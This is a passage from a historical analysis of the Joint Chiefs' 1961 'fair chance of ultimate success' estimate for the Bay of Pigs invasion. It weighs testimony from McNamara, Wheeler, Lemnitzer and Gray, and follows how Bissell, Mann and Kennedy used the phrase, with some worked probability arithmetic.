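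McNamara had spoken to the group on 3 May. Friedman cites him as someone who took the Chiefs' paper as a warning, and paraphrases him as saying he knew they thought the plan unlikely to work. The inquiry's record of that session is milder. McNamara said the Chiefs had considered the plan "marginal" but still believed it had "sufficient chance of success to warrant its implementation". After all the later changes, he said, they still thought it marginal and "still wanted to give it a try".

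"Marginal" is another verbal probability, which could mean either unlikely or only just good enough. The rest of McNamara's answer favours the second sense. He does not mention the words "fair chance" in the record, so it cannot show how he read them in February. On 28 January, before the Chiefs wrote their evaluation, he had already questioned whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile, so his doubts need not have come from them.

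McNamara was also an unreliable witness to what the Chiefs thought. He placed their review in early January, about a month too soon, and believed they had preferred the Zapata plan to Trinidad. When the group asked Lemnitzer about this two weeks later, he said he could not understand how McNamara had got that impression. Lemnitzer had notes of two occasions when he told McNamara that the Chiefs preferred Trinidad, and the Chiefs had also said so in writing.

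McNamara had an interest in spreading the responsibility. He called the invasion "a Government debacle" and said that everyone in the room had approved the plan. He protected his reputation for judgement by describing the plan as marginal, and his statement that the Chiefs had wanted to try it anyway implied that he had not overruled them.

His most useful evidence is a number. Asked about popular uprisings, he said that people had understood there to be "a substantial possibility" of them, perhaps four or five chances in ten, and that this was why they considered the whole operation marginal. He did not say where the estimate came from. But it allows a rough check on Gray, because if Castro's overthrow required an uprising, the overall odds could not have been higher than the odds of the uprising. Suppose that McNamara meant the chance of a sufficient uprising after a successful landing.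 For the overall chance to be 30%, the Brigade's chance of landing and holding on long enough would have to be:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, or 75%, if the chance of an uprising was four in ten

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, or 60%, if it was five in ten

A 60% to 75% chance of holding the beachhead fits the Chiefs' "favorable assessment" of initial military success quite well, so Gray's number is at least compatible with a paper that sounded confident about the landing. This does not show that anyone made this calculation in 1961, and McNamara was describing expectations for the final plan, which had a different landing site and a larger force.

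### Wheeler, Burke and Lemnitzer

Wheeler testified after McNamara on 3 May. His testimony matters because, if the official history is right, he chose the word "fair". He told the group that the evaluation had ended by giving the plan a fair chance, and that the officers had pointed out, "however", that their conclusions rested on hearsay. If the note-taker recorded "however" correctly, Wheeler regarded "fair chance" as encouraging and the hearsay as the warning, whereas Gray had meant "fair chance" itself as the warning.

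Wheeler used the word again when he discussed the Zapata plan. He recalled that Lemnitzer had asked how the exiles would get out if things went badly, and was told they would fade into the swamps and move to the mountains. "I felt that this had less than a fair chance of success", he said. "This" could mean the escape or the whole Zapata plan. Either way, he was treating "fair" as a standard a sound plan should meet. So it is quite possible that the two officers who settled on the word in February understood it differently.

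Wheeler had reasons to speak well of the February evaluation. He had supervised it, and a favorable account of Trinidad strengthened his complaint to the group that planners had later "walked away from" the original plan, especially its air support. His staff's work on Zapata had been less thorough, and after several questions he admitted that nobody on the Joint Staff had studied in detail whether guerrillas could survive in the swamps.

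Burke spoke only one sentence that day, saying he had had misgivings about the plan, "but none that were crucial". As a member of the group he was both judge and witness, and the answer protected him in both roles because it showed he had seen problems but none that obliged him to object. His misgivings were probably real, since on 28 January he had wondered how long the Cubans could stay on the beach, but they don't show whether he would have put the odds at 30% or 60%.

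Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained his conduct to Taylor's group at the Pentagon on 18 May, in its seventeenth meeting according to the source notes in the State Department's *Cuba, 1961–1962*. The group had already written its first conclusions in a preliminary report, which Pfeiffer notes it had finished a week earlier, and had briefed Kennedy on the report on 16 May.

He began by limiting the Chiefs' responsibility. According to the record of his testimony, their role had been to appraise the plan, offer constructive criticism and help the CIA with training and details. He did not regard this as approval, but said the Chiefs had supported the plan because they believed it was feasible, and it was therefore "all right to go". When a questioner suggested that the Chiefs would have spoken up if they had doubted the plan's feasibility, he replied, "I'm sure they would."

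"Feasible" is consistent with a 30% chance of success, since a surgeon can call an operation feasible even when most patients die of it, but it is a poor word for a warning. If Lemnitzer had thought in February that the plan would probably fail, this was an obvious moment to tell the inquiry that the Chiefs had said so in writing, but he did not. He may have avoided it because the inquiry would then have asked why he later supported a weaker version of the plan.

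The group asked Lemnitzer to compare the two plans. He said he could find words to rate Zapata below a fair chance, but that the Chiefs had thought "fair" was right for both, with Zapata's chance "of a lower grade". His "fair" therefore covered a range of odds. If Trinidad's chance was 30%, Zapata's must have been lower, perhaps 20% or 25%, and he was telling the inquiry that the Chiefs had considered a plan with those odds all right to go. His answer is easier to understand if Trinidad's chance was nearer 60%.

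The paper had left "ultimate success" undefined. When asked whether he meant the overthrow of Castro, Lemnitzer said yes. He had never counted on holding the beachhead indefinitely, and expected it to trigger further action by guerrillas and other opponents of Castro throughout Cuba. He gave this definition three months after the evaluation, but it matches the most natural reading of the text. It also makes high odds harder to justify, because the overthrow depended on a popular reaction that the Chiefs had not firmly estimated.

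Within weeks, other people had begun to misremember the estimate. At an earlier session of the inquiry, a witness recalled that the Chiefs had given the exiles "a reasonable chance" of gaining a foothold and had made ultimate success depend on revolts inside Cuba. He was right about the revolts, but the original word was "fair", and it described the chance of ultimate success rather than of a successful landing.

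Gray was in the room on 18 May and spoke about withdrawal by sea, the development of the Zapata plan and the cancelled air strikes. But when Lemnitzer explained what "a fair chance" had meant for the two landing sites, Gray did not add that he had thought the odds were three in ten. His silence proves little, because a brigadier general would have needed unusual nerve to correct the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in front of the Attorney General. Still, he passed up an early opportunity to put the number on record.

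### Whether the Chiefs believed 30%

The claim that the Joint Chiefs believed the odds were 30% is too strong. It depends on one man, Gray, remembering after fifteen years what he or others had thought. He had known all that time that the invasion failed, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it. Shoup's answer is evidence against the claim, and neither Lemnitzer nor Burke described the plan as a probable failure.

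Pfeiffer, by contrast, writes that the Pentagon's support grew as the Chiefs' evaluations indicated that success was likelier than failure, which implies a chance above 50%. The Chiefs did not write that either. On McNamara's figures, an overthrow that needed an uprising had only a four or five in ten chance even if the landing was certain to succeed. A reader could get above 50% only by counting something less as success, such as the Brigade surviving as guerrillas. The higher reading also suited Pfeiffer's defence of the CIA, because it made it look as if the military had thought the agency's plan likely to succeed.

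There are good reasons to believe Gray about his own opinion. He led the officers who drafted the paper, so he was well placed to know what they had intended. In January he had twice told officials that removing Castro would take US forces or open American backing, and his directorate had called the plan's possible success "very doubtful". He could well have thought in early February that the chance was three in ten, and hindsight is a much weaker explanation when papers written before the invasion show the same pessimism.

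Gray also told Wyden that he had failed to insist on figures and that the omission had contributed to a disaster. Admitting a fault usually makes a witness more believable, but this admission is less damaging than it looks. An officer who says he judged the plan correctly but worded the judgement badly admits a smaller mistake than one who says he expected it to work. By the mid-1970s, when everyone knew how the invasion had ended, an officer no longer had reason to be embarrassed about having foreseen its failure.

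Gray's account is much weaker evidence of what the five Chiefs meant. General White saw little hope of a successful popular uprising when he wrote to his colleagues on 10 January, so he may have agreed with Gray. Shoup almost certainly did not. Lemnitzer's answers are consistent with a chance of either 30% or 60%. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the officer who led the drafting remembered, about fifteen years later, having put the odds at three in ten.

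## How Kennedy and his advisers used the estimate, February to April 1961

The Chiefs wrote their evaluation for McNamara and, once he agreed, for the CIA. They did not address it to Kennedy, who learned about it mainly from Bissell, the plan's chief advocate. The version Kennedy heard differed from what the Chiefs had written.

### From the Joint Chiefs to the President

On 7 February, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA met to discuss the plan and the Chiefs' evaluation of it. A memorandum on the meeting, quoted in the National Security Archive chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reprints, records that the soundness of the plan was "at no time questioned". This went further than the Chiefs' conclusions, which called only the scheme for securing the beachhead basically sound and described the supply arrangements as marginal.

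The officials saw the main uncertainties and asked whether the exiles could get from the landing site to the mountains, how likely a popular uprising was, and whether US forces would have to intervene to ensure success. They could not agree on a recommendation. Richard Goodwin, a White House adviser, reminded them that Kennedy wanted people with unresolved differences to come to his office and argue them out in front of him.

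Kennedy discussed the evaluation with his advisers the next day, and Bissell presented it. According to the White House minute of the meeting, Bissell reported that the Chiefs, after careful study, gave the plan a fair chance of success. By success he meant that the Brigade could survive, hold ground and attract growing support from Cubans. At worst, he said, the men should be able to fight their way into the Escambray and carry on as guerrillas.

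The Chiefs had defined success differently. In their memorandum to McNamara, the phrase most naturally referred to Castro's overthrow, and in the annex it referred to a beachhead that set off uprisings throughout the island. Bissell's version was easier to achieve than either, so a "fair chance" of achieving it weakened his own case. The Chiefs had given "a favorable assessment" of initial military success, so anyone who took Bissell literally would have thought the Chiefs rated the Brigade's chance of surviving on the beach lower than they did. But Kennedy's recorded concern that day was how visible the invasion would be, and he pressed for alternatives to it. He and his advisers probably heard "fair" as encouragement.

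Bissell's summary, as recorded in the minute, also left out the Chiefs' reservations about the troops, the supply arrangements and the need for surprise. He predicted growing Cuban support as part of the operation's success, so a listener could easily miss that the Chiefs had treated that support as a condition for success that they could not estimate.

Later accounts of the assessment did keep the option of retreating to the mountains. According to the State Department's summary of the published documents, Kennedy focused on this option, which made the proposal more palatable to him. It made failure look less serious, though it did not make victory more likely, because a few hundred more men in the Escambray mountains might hardly be noticed abroad, while a defeated invasion would be a public humiliation.

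There is no good evidence that Kennedy read the evaluation. The State Department's summary describes a discussion of it on 8 February, which he could have followed from Bissell's briefing alone. The CIA prepared a separate briefing paper for him that month, which the agency's inspector general later attached to his review of the operation, Kirkpatrick (1961), *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*. When Taylor's inquiry asked McNamara whether secrecy explained the absence of written documents, he said yes, and according to the inquiry's notes of 3 May, he insisted that all future decisions be in writing. Kennedy most likely knew the estimate as a phrase he had heard, and the more cautious use of "fair chance" was near the end of an annex.

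### Bissell and Mann

In a paper dated 17 February, Bissell argued that Castro was growing stronger every day and that soon only a complete embargo or open military force would remove him. (The chronology dates the paper to 19 February, but that must be wrong, since Bundy passed it to Kennedy on the 18th.) Bissell also warned that if the United States disbanded the Brigade, its members would be angry and would talk to reporters. Officials called this the disposal problem.

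His own estimate was higher than the Chiefs'. In a passage that the A-Mark Foundation reprints, he wrote that the exile force had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro, or at the very least of causing a damaging civil war. He cited the Chiefs in support, explaining their "fair chance of ultimate success" as the chance of setting off a major revolt that would eventually succeed. He also said they believed that, if this failed, the landing would in all likelihood establish a powerful guerrilla force that could hold out almost indefinitely.

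Bissell's reading of "ultimate success" was reasonable and close to the definition Lemnitzer gave the inquiry in May. The claim about the guerrillas was much stronger than anything the Chiefs had written. Their officers thought the Brigade "should be able" to join the existing bands and fight on with them, but did not predict how long it would last. Bissell also made it easy to assume that the two estimates agreed by placing the Chiefs' "fair" alongside his own "good". If the evaluation had included a figure of three in ten, he would have had to explain the difference.

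Thomas Mann, the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs, used the same evaluation to argue against the landing. In a memorandum of 15 February he quoted the Chiefs' statement that ultimate success would depend on political factors, meaning a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Mann thought that a prompt uprising on the necessary scale was unlikely, and that without one the United States would have to abandon the Brigade, supply it in the mountains by air for a long time, or send in its own forces.

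Mann and Bissell, the main opponents in the debate, drew on neighbouring paragraphs of the same document, Mann taking the condition from paragraph p and Bissell the odds from paragraph q. A careful reader of both their papers could have put the two together and asked Bissell whether the fair chance already allowed for the possibility that Cubans would not rise. Kennedy could have done this, because Bundy sent him both papers on 18 February with a covering note, which the A-Mark Foundation reprints: "Since I think you lean toward Mann's view, I have put Bissell on top." Bundy himself wanted a trade embargo first, then several months for opposition to build inside Cuba, then the landing.

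Kennedy met his advisers on 17 or 18 February (the State Department's summary and the chronology reprinted by the A-Mark Foundation give different dates). Bissell argued for the landing, while Rusk wanted to delay and build support in the Organization of American States. Kennedy leaned towards something more moderate, such as infiltrating the exiles in large numbers, and asked for a study of all the alternatives. According to the chronology, he made no decision, and the landing planned for 5 March slipped by a month. Kennedy had good political reasons for waiting, but the Chiefs' estimate was for "timely execution" and was already going out of date.

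### The inspection in Guatemala

Three officers made the inspection in Guatemala that the Chiefs had asked for in February, and the Chiefs submitted the findings on 10 March. The State Department's summary describes the team as generally positive about the men's equipment, training and morale. The officers thought the Brigade could be ready to fight by 1 April, although Castro's forces would heavily outnumber it. Their logistics specialist found the preparations inadequate.

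According to later accounts of the invasion, the team's air specialist saw the activity at the exiles' bases and put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15. The figure is not in the State Department's summary, so it is probable but not established. If the accounts are right, an officer wrote down odds only five weeks after Gray had left his own out. But the specialist's odds applied to one step of the plan, while Gray's three in ten was for the whole operation.

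Odds of 85 to 15 against surprise mean a 15% chance of achieving it. The consequences for the rest of the plan were serious, because the Chiefs had made the success of the air strikes conditional on surprise, and Gray's officers had assumed complete surprise when they estimated that the Brigade could hold out for four days. The overall chance was:

P(success) = 0.15 × P(success with surprise) + 0.85 × P(success without surprise)

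Suppose that surprise guaranteed victory, which nobody believed. For the overall chance to be 30%, the chance of success without surprise would still have to be:

(0.30 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.176, or nearly 18%

If the landing could not work without surprise, its overall chance of success was at most 15%, half of Gray's figure.

The significance of the specialist's 15% estimate depends on what the specialist meant by surprise. The *New York Times* had put the training base on its front page in January, so Castro already expected some kind of attack. The Brigade mainly needed to keep him from learning the day and the beach. If 15% was the chance of hiding the whole operation, the chance of hiding the landing site could have been much higher.

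The estimated odds of surprise seem to have had little effect on anyone. Wheeler told the inquiry that the inspectors had found "several weaknesses, particularly in logistics", so the Joint Staff had sent a lieutenant colonel to help the Brigade with its amphibious supply. The inquiry's notes do not record him mentioning the odds of surprise. Nor did McNamara mention them when he listed the changes that had raised or lowered the plan's chances. Taylor's group had the report, because an entry in the archival catalogue SNAC, *Annex No. 10 Evaluation of the CIA Cuban Volunteer Task Force* (1961), lists it among the supplements to Taylor's own. But the State Department's account of the White House meeting on 11 March, the day after the Chiefs submitted the report, does not indicate that Kennedy heard the figure.

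If the estimate of a 15% chance of surprise is genuine, somebody still needed to work out what it meant for the chances of overthrowing Castro, and tell the President.

### Kennedy's objection and the new landing site

At the meeting of 11 March, Bissell presented four ways of using the exile force and recommended a landing at Trinidad. According to the chronology reprinted by the A-Mark Foundation, the CIA expected the Brigade to seize a beachhead next to guerrilla country, land a provisional government and repel militia attacks, inflicting heavy losses. The CIA expected defections and widespread rebellion to follow; if they did not, the Brigade would retreat to the mountains. Bissell also argued that it would not be feasible to hold the force together beyond early April.

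Kennedy was prepared to proceed despite the danger, but he refused to back a landing that made the American role so obvious. He seems to have accepted the military risk as the CIA had described it. Bundy (1961), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 31*, recorded that the President expected to authorise support for Cubans returning to their homeland, but believed the best possible plan "has not yet been presented". Kennedy wanted new proposals promptly.

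The CIA now needed a less spectacular landing and a captured airfield from which the exiles' B-26 bombers could plausibly be said to be flying. Before the meeting, the planners had already agreed to give up air strikes ahead of the landing day to meet the State Department's objections, according to the inquiry's record of its fourth meeting.

Joint Staff officers heard a briefing on three alternatives to the Trinidad plan on 14 March. The next day, the Joint Chiefs chose the landing at the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of Trinidad, as the best of the three and called it "feasible". They added that the area's inaccessibility might limit the support they anticipated from the population. They also concluded that none of the alternatives was as feasible or as likely to accomplish the objective as Trinidad (paraphrased in a chronology entry reprinted by the A-Mark Foundation).

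A witness, probably Gray, told the inquiry that the Chiefs had spent about an hour on the question. He pointed out that Trinidad was still a possibility at the time, so the Chiefs may not have realised that they were judging the plan Kennedy would adopt. Another participant said there had been no plan at that stage, "only concepts". The Chiefs' paper of 15 March did not mention air strikes. According to Gray's notes, they understood that the exiles would bomb Castro's airfields on the day of the landing and not before.

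The February evaluation of Trinidad in effect became the basis for judging Zapata. Wheeler recalled that the Joint Staff had considered Zapata for no more than 48 hours, which he thought was long enough because the new plan used the same way of landing at a different site. He answered "Yes, sir" when a questioner suggested that the officers had carefully evaluated Trinidad and then assumed that everything in that plan still held, apart from adjustments for the new beach.

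On 15 March Kennedy objected to the CIA's proposal to finish the landing after dawn and asked for one more change, so that the ships would be well away from the shore by first light. The CIA revised the plan within a day. Kennedy approved it on 16 March but kept the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing. Dulles later regretted not asking the Navy what a night landing on an unfamiliar coast would require.

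When the inquiry asked whether anyone had presented the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad at the meeting of 16 March, the witness answered, "I don't think so". If he was right, Kennedy approved Zapata without being reminded that the Chiefs thought it less likely to work than Trinidad, which he had just rejected. McNamara could not have reminded him, because McNamara believed that the Chiefs preferred Zapata.

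### What was left of the February estimate

The table compares the Chiefs' assumptions on 3 February, as published by the State Department, with the situation by mid-April. The right-hand column draws on the department's later summary and testimony to Taylor's inquiry.

| Assumption on 3 February | Situation by mid-April |
|---|---|
| A "timely" landing, planned for early March | Landing set for 17 April |
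| Air strikes the day before the landing and on the day itself | A limited strike two days before, and a second at dawn on the day, which Kennedy cancelled |
| Guerrilla country beside the beachhead, with an estimated 660 guerrillas within 25 miles | Swamp, far from the Escambray |
| A town in the beachhead area and "considerable local support" | Few inhabitants, and a warning from the Chiefs that support might be limited |
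| Two days before substantial Cuban forces could arrive | 6,000 troops with tanks and artillery within about ten hours' reach |
| About 1,000 men with marginal supply arrangements | About 1,400 men with more supplies |

The last change, a larger force, did raise the chances of success, as McNamara told the inquiry. The swamp also had advantages, because only a few roads crossed it and the Brigade hoped to block them. But most of the changes lowered the chances, and some made the effects of others worse. Fewer air strikes would leave more of Castro's aircraft to attack the ships, and the Brigade would need those ships more because, with fewer people nearby, it could not expect many local recruits or supplies.

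The time Castro's army took to arrive mattered a great deal. In February the drafters had expected that only about a battalion could set out by the night of the landing, and that a coordinated attack would take about four days to mount. Gray's officers had estimated that the Brigade could last four days. The CIA's planners later told the inquiry that the exiles needed to hold the beachhead for about a week to provoke adequate uprisings, and that they had expected no major revolt until the invaders had taken towns in Matanzas Province. By those figures, the Brigade would probably be defeated before the uprising that was supposed to save it. Taylor's group asked whether anyone had explained this requirement to the Chiefs. The witness, probably Bissell, could say only that he believed the CIA had given them "the impression" that the beachhead should last at least a week.

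These figures need some caution because the planners spoke after the defeat and the four-day estimate comes from Wyden's book. But the gap already existed in the Trinidad plan, before Zapata replaced it, and anyone who had asked in February how soon the uprising had to come could have found it.

Nobody seems to have estimated new odds for the Zapata plan. On 15 March the Chiefs ranked it below Trinidad, but they had never put a number on Trinidad's chance of success, so McNamara could learn only that Zapata's was lower. Their description of Zapata as "feasible" gave him no better idea of the odds.

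The CIA produced figures on Cuban opinion, but these were head counts rather than probabilities. Agents at first reported 20,000 to 30,000 likely supporters of an invasion, and later reports reduced this to 2,500 to 3,000 active guerrillas. A paper of 3 March estimated that 2,500 to 3,000 people were actively engaged against Castro, with 20,000 potential supporters, and that 25% of Cubans opposed the regime.

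A paper dated 16 March, apparently the CIA's and released by the National Archives, used the same percentage for a much stronger claim. It estimated that a well-armed force which secured a lodgement would receive "the active support of 25% of the Cuban populace" and that no more than 20% would oppose it. Opposing a government privately is far less dangerous than helping an invasion, so the 25% in the earlier paper did not justify the 25% in this one. The 16 March paper then refers to the "remaining 65%", although 25% and 20% leave 55%, so someone either miscopied a figure or made an arithmetic error. When Taylor's group asked whether anyone had formally estimated the likelihood of sufficient uprisings, the witness answered with the figures from the 3 March paper.

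One reason the planners did not press the question harder was that Bissell had concluded in November that he would have to place "only minor reliance on any resistance force", as Bates and Rosenbloom quote him. He treated the Brigade as the main instrument and expected its success to bring about an uprising. The Chiefs thought the operation could not ultimately succeed without an uprising or more troops. Both sides could discuss a "fair chance" for weeks without noticing that they disagreed about what would bring Castro down.

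### The retreat that no longer existed

On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the Brigade could disperse into the countryside and become guerrillas if the invasion failed, as earlier versions of the plan had assumed. Bissell told him it could not. According to the State Department's summary, he said the whole force would have to be withdrawn if the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed.

This was the most important correction Kennedy received before the invasion, but it apparently had no lasting effect on his thinking. McNamara told Taylor's inquiry that the government had "always considered" that the force could either leave by sea or go through the swamp into the mountains. He thought Kennedy certainly had the second possibility in mind. When the inquiry asked the planners whether Kennedy believed the men could disappear as guerrillas, one answered yes. The inquiry concluded that this belief had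 "greatly influenced" Kennedy and his senior officials.

Perhaps Kennedy heard "withdrawn" as another acceptable way out. An evacuation by sea would at least save the men. But it would have been very hard to carry out, as Wheeler admitted, because a force under attack needs naval gunfire or air cover to get off a beach, and Kennedy had ruled out open American help. Wheeler thought that hard-pressed men had a better chance of escaping as guerrillas. He understood that guerrillas had been operating in the swamps for a hundred years, but one of his questioners replied that this was before helicopters.

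The Brigade was not well prepared for such a retreat either. Its officers and first recruits, about 375 men, had trained at length in guerrilla warfare, but most of the others had joined after the CIA turned the project into a conventional landing.

In February the Chiefs' officers had counted a retreat to the mountains as a partial success. Such a retreat was almost impossible from the Bay of Pigs, which lowered the odds of even partial success. An official who still relied on the February paper would also have underestimated how bad a failure could be.

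### The last weeks

On 4 April Kennedy brought Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to a meeting on the plan. Fulbright spoke against it, mainly on political and moral grounds, while Kennedy's other advisers there supported it. Fulbright had no staff to assess the landing itself and was hearing the plan for the first time, so he could hardly have got a military judgement reconsidered when the Chiefs themselves were not disputing it.

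The group met again two days later. According to Gray's notes, which the State Department quotes, Rusk told Kennedy that the plan "was as good as could be devised". Rusk was comparing it with other plans, and he could have said the same of a plan with one chance in ten of success if all the others were worse. He then suggested considering what the United States would do if the exiles called for help and how the Soviet Union might respond.

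Kennedy asked a better military question than most of his advisers did when he asked whether an air strike before the landing would not act as "an alarm bell". The inspector had reportedly put the odds against achieving surprise at 85 to 15. Gray recorded no estimate in reply. Kennedy also asked for the last date on which he could cancel (16 April) and where the force would go if he did. Bissell said that the CIA would divert it to Vieques, off Puerto Rico. Gray wrote up his notes on the meeting on 9 May, so hindsight may have affected his selection, but the questions fit Kennedy's concerns at earlier meetings. Kennedy ended by limiting the air strikes to essential targets. He still wanted to be able to deny the American role, although he recognised that other countries would accuse the United States anyway.

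The last assessment came from Colonel Hawkins, the CIA's own planner. Asked for his opinion of the Brigade, he telegraphed on 13 April that the past few days had increased his confidence that the force could accomplish both its initial combat missions and "the ultimate objective of Castro's overthrow". He added that the Brigade's leaders were very confident and that he shared their confidence. According to the State Department's summary, the telegram largely removed Kennedy's remaining doubts.

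Hawkins was an experienced Marine and had seen the troops, whereas the February evaluation was written by people who had not. He could judge the troops' morale and their skill with weapons, but he could not learn at the exiles' base whether people in Cuba would revolt. The Chiefs had separated initial from ultimate success for this reason, and Hawkins combined the two again in one sentence. He had also led the planning, so Kennedy was relying on a planner's opinion of his own work. Bissell later attached the telegram to a section of his defence of the project that dealt with whether the plan had been adequate (Bissell, *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*).

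The exiles' bombers attacked Castro's airfields on 15 April. They destroyed only part of his air force, and the raid cost the invasion much of its surprise. On the evening of 16 April Kennedy, on Rusk's advice, postponed the strike planned for the next dawn until aircraft could fly from the airstrip the Brigade was to capture. Bissell and General Charles Cabell, Dulles's deputy, protested but turned down Rusk's offer to let them speak to the President. The Brigade landed early on 17 April. By mid-morning Castro's remaining aircraft had sunk two of its ships, the *Houston* and the *Río Escondido*, with much of the ammunition, and the other ships fled to sea. Castro's tanks attacked the beachhead on 18 April. The next morning Kennedy allowed six unmarked US jets to protect a resupply flight for an hour, but the exiles' bombers arrived an hour early because of a mistake over time zones, and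 Castro's jets drove them off. No major uprising occurred. The Cuba Study Group (1961), Taylor's inquiry, gave the shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause of defeat and put the surrender at about 2 p.m. on 19 April.

### "Just sat there nodding"

Kennedy took public responsibility, but in private he is said to have complained bitterly that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding" while others told him the plan would work. The remark appears in books about Kennedy and is hard to trace to any record from the time. The State Department's summary draws on notes that Chester Bowles, the Under Secretary of State, made of meetings after the defeat. Bowles described Kennedy as "really quite shattered" on 20 April and the mood as "almost savage", with everyone blaming everyone else. The passages quoted from his notes do not include the complaint. Kennedy could plausibly have said it in anger,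 but it is weak evidence of how the Chiefs had behaved.

There is better evidence for a milder version. Taylor's group concluded that the Chiefs had not adequately assessed the plan's military feasibility and had given the impression of approving Zapata despite their reservations. Burke was a member of the group, so he was partly criticising himself. The testimony about 16 March also supports the milder version. The Chiefs had told McNamara in writing that Trinidad was better, but apparently nobody repeated this in front of Kennedy when he made his choice.

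The Chiefs sometimes raised concerns. Wheeler remembered them debating the first air strikes "at every meeting", and understood their general view to be that air support was critical. Lemnitzer asked how the Brigade would escape if things went badly. In February the Chiefs had written seventeen conclusions, many of them reservations, which Kennedy probably never read. He had encouraged officials to settle their differences by arguing aloud in his office, but the Chiefs seldom did so. They were also absent when he cancelled the dawn air strike. McNamara told the inquiry that this was the only meeting neither he nor the Chiefs had attended.

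## Whether plainer odds would have changed the decision

Taylor's group gave Kennedy its report on 13 June 1961. None of the report's ten conclusions concerned the words "fair chance". In the accompanying narrative, the group quoted the end of the Chiefs' February evaluation and then wrote that the Chiefs had supported the Trinidad plan as one with "a fair chance of success". The group dropped the word "ultimate" and treated the phrase as support for the plan. Admiral Burke, one of the group's four members, had approved the evaluation as one of the Chiefs, so he could have objected if he considered the phrase a warning.

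### What the inquiries blamed

The group criticised the Chiefs mainly for how they worked. The Chiefs discussed the plan together four times after 15 March, but they considered the changes piecemeal and never reviewed the final version, which reached them only on 15 April. They relied on oral briefings, so individual Chiefs understood important features of the plan differently. Because they did not object, they seemed to approve Zapata, although they had said they preferred Trinidad.

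The group thought the operation had always been marginal and that each new restriction made it more so. It concluded that officials should have rejected any restriction meant to hide the American role if it reduced the chance of success. To follow that rule, they would have needed an estimate of the chance before and after each restriction, and nobody seems to have made one.

In October 1961, after his staff had interviewed about 125 CIA employees, the agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, blamed it for four "extremely serious mistakes" in planning. One was failing to tell Kennedy "that success had become dubious" and to recommend cancelling the invasion. Another was failing to ask experienced officers outside the project for a dispassionate appraisal. He concluded that the CIA had "failed to appraise the chances of success realistically" and had chosen to gamble "at rapidly decreasing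 odds".

Bissell replied in January 1962 with a paper drafted by his assistant Tracy Barnes, according to *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998). He conceded that the appraisal of the chances "may well have been faulty". The CIA might have underestimated the skill of Castro's commanders, the morale of his militia and the danger from his jets, and it had exaggerated what the exiles could do. But he argued that nobody could tell how serious the error was, because Kennedy had cancelled a dawn air strike that was part of the plan the CIA appraised.

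This is a weak defence of the estimate. The State Department had been objecting to air strikes for months, and the planners had already given some of them up, so a realistic forecast had to allow for the chance of losing more. Suppose that the plan had a 60% chance with the dawn strike and none without it, and that there was one chance in three that Kennedy would cancel the strike. The chance of success before he decided was then:

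0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40, or 40%

Bissell also admitted that the strike might not have destroyed Castro's aircraft, and that the invasion might have failed even with control of the air. Both possibilities lower the figure further.

Neither man was a neutral judge. Bissell was defending his own project. Kirkpatrick had offended his superiors by giving his survey to the incoming director, John McCone, before showing it to them, and colleagues gossiped that he wanted Bissell's job. Warner still thinks highly of Kirkpatrick's competence, and finds that the two sides were arguing about different things. Kirkpatrick asked why one cancelled air strike could ruin the plan, while Barnes insisted that the plan had never had a proper test.

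Kennedy's own remedy concerned how advice reached him. On 28 June, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 55* (Kennedy, 1961), he told the Chiefs that he expected their advice "direct and unfiltered". They had to make sure officials clearly understood the military factors before deciding, and a Chief who attended a meeting alone had to speak for all five.

These rules would have dealt with some of the failures of that spring, when Kennedy heard the Chiefs' evaluation from Bissell and apparently never heard that they preferred Trinidad. But he did not ask the Chiefs for odds or a definition of success. They could have complied fully by telling him directly that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success." The directive is also weak evidence of Kennedy's own diagnosis, because it closely paraphrases a recommendation from Taylor's group.

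### The case that the wording mattered

Gray thought that the misreading of "fair" had contributed to the disaster, and Wyden and Friedman both reported his view. The best argument for it is that people who disagreed about the landing could all accept the phrase. Bissell could cite it alongside his own "good chance", but he could not have done so with odds of three in ten. On 8 February he would have had to tell a president who was already looking for alternatives that the Chiefs expected the plan to fail.

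A number is also harder to change by accident. Within five months, Taylor's group had left out the word "ultimate", and one of its witnesses remembered "fair" as "reasonable". Someone repeating "three in ten" might forget which event it described, but would be unlikely to make it sound encouraging.

Kennedy seems to have been open to persuasion until the end. If Colonel Hawkins's telegram could reassure him four days before the landing, an estimate of poor odds from the Joint Chiefs might have worried him just as much.

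However, this argument assumes that the Chiefs would have written down Gray's number, and Wheeler and Shoup at least seem to have been more hopeful than he was. If Gray had insisted on a figure, the Chiefs would have had to agree on one, and they might have settled on 50% or 60%. Kennedy would then have received a clearer but more optimistic assessment, which Bissell could have quoted to make a stronger case for the invasion.

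Any odds would probably have been hard to agree on. Even after the battle, Taylor's group could not agree on whether the Brigade would have accomplished its mission with enough ammunition and without Castro's aircraft overhead. Its report states that the beachhead probably could not have survived long without substantial help from the Cuban population or open American assistance. Burke and Dulles called this conjecture in a dissenting footnote. They thought a local success could have caused "a chain reaction of success throughout Cuba".

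### What each side expected after a failed landing

In *Ships in the Night*, the historian Piero Gleijeses (1995) argues that the misunderstanding was between the CIA and the White House, which each assumed that they were speaking the same language when they were speaking "in utterly different tongues". He rejects the view that Kennedy approved the invasion simply because his young staff served him badly, because his campaign promises trapped him, or because the CIA was arrogant.

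Kennedy's officials and the CIA's differed about what would happen if the Brigade could not hold the beach. As Warner summarises the argument, Kennedy's officials believed that the men could escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas. CIA officials, from Dulles down to the branch chief who ran the project, professed the same belief, but they tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in US troops before he let the Brigade be destroyed.

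CIA officers had learned from Guatemala in 1954 to be relaxed about such gaps. Headquarters had almost given up on that operation when the Guatemalan army suddenly turned against President Jacobo Arbenz. Bissell later told Gleijeses that one could plan the first phases of such an operation, "but not what happens next". Warner adds that Bissell probably expected an assassin working for the CIA to kill Castro before the Brigade landed. The officers who planned the landing did not know about the assassination plots.

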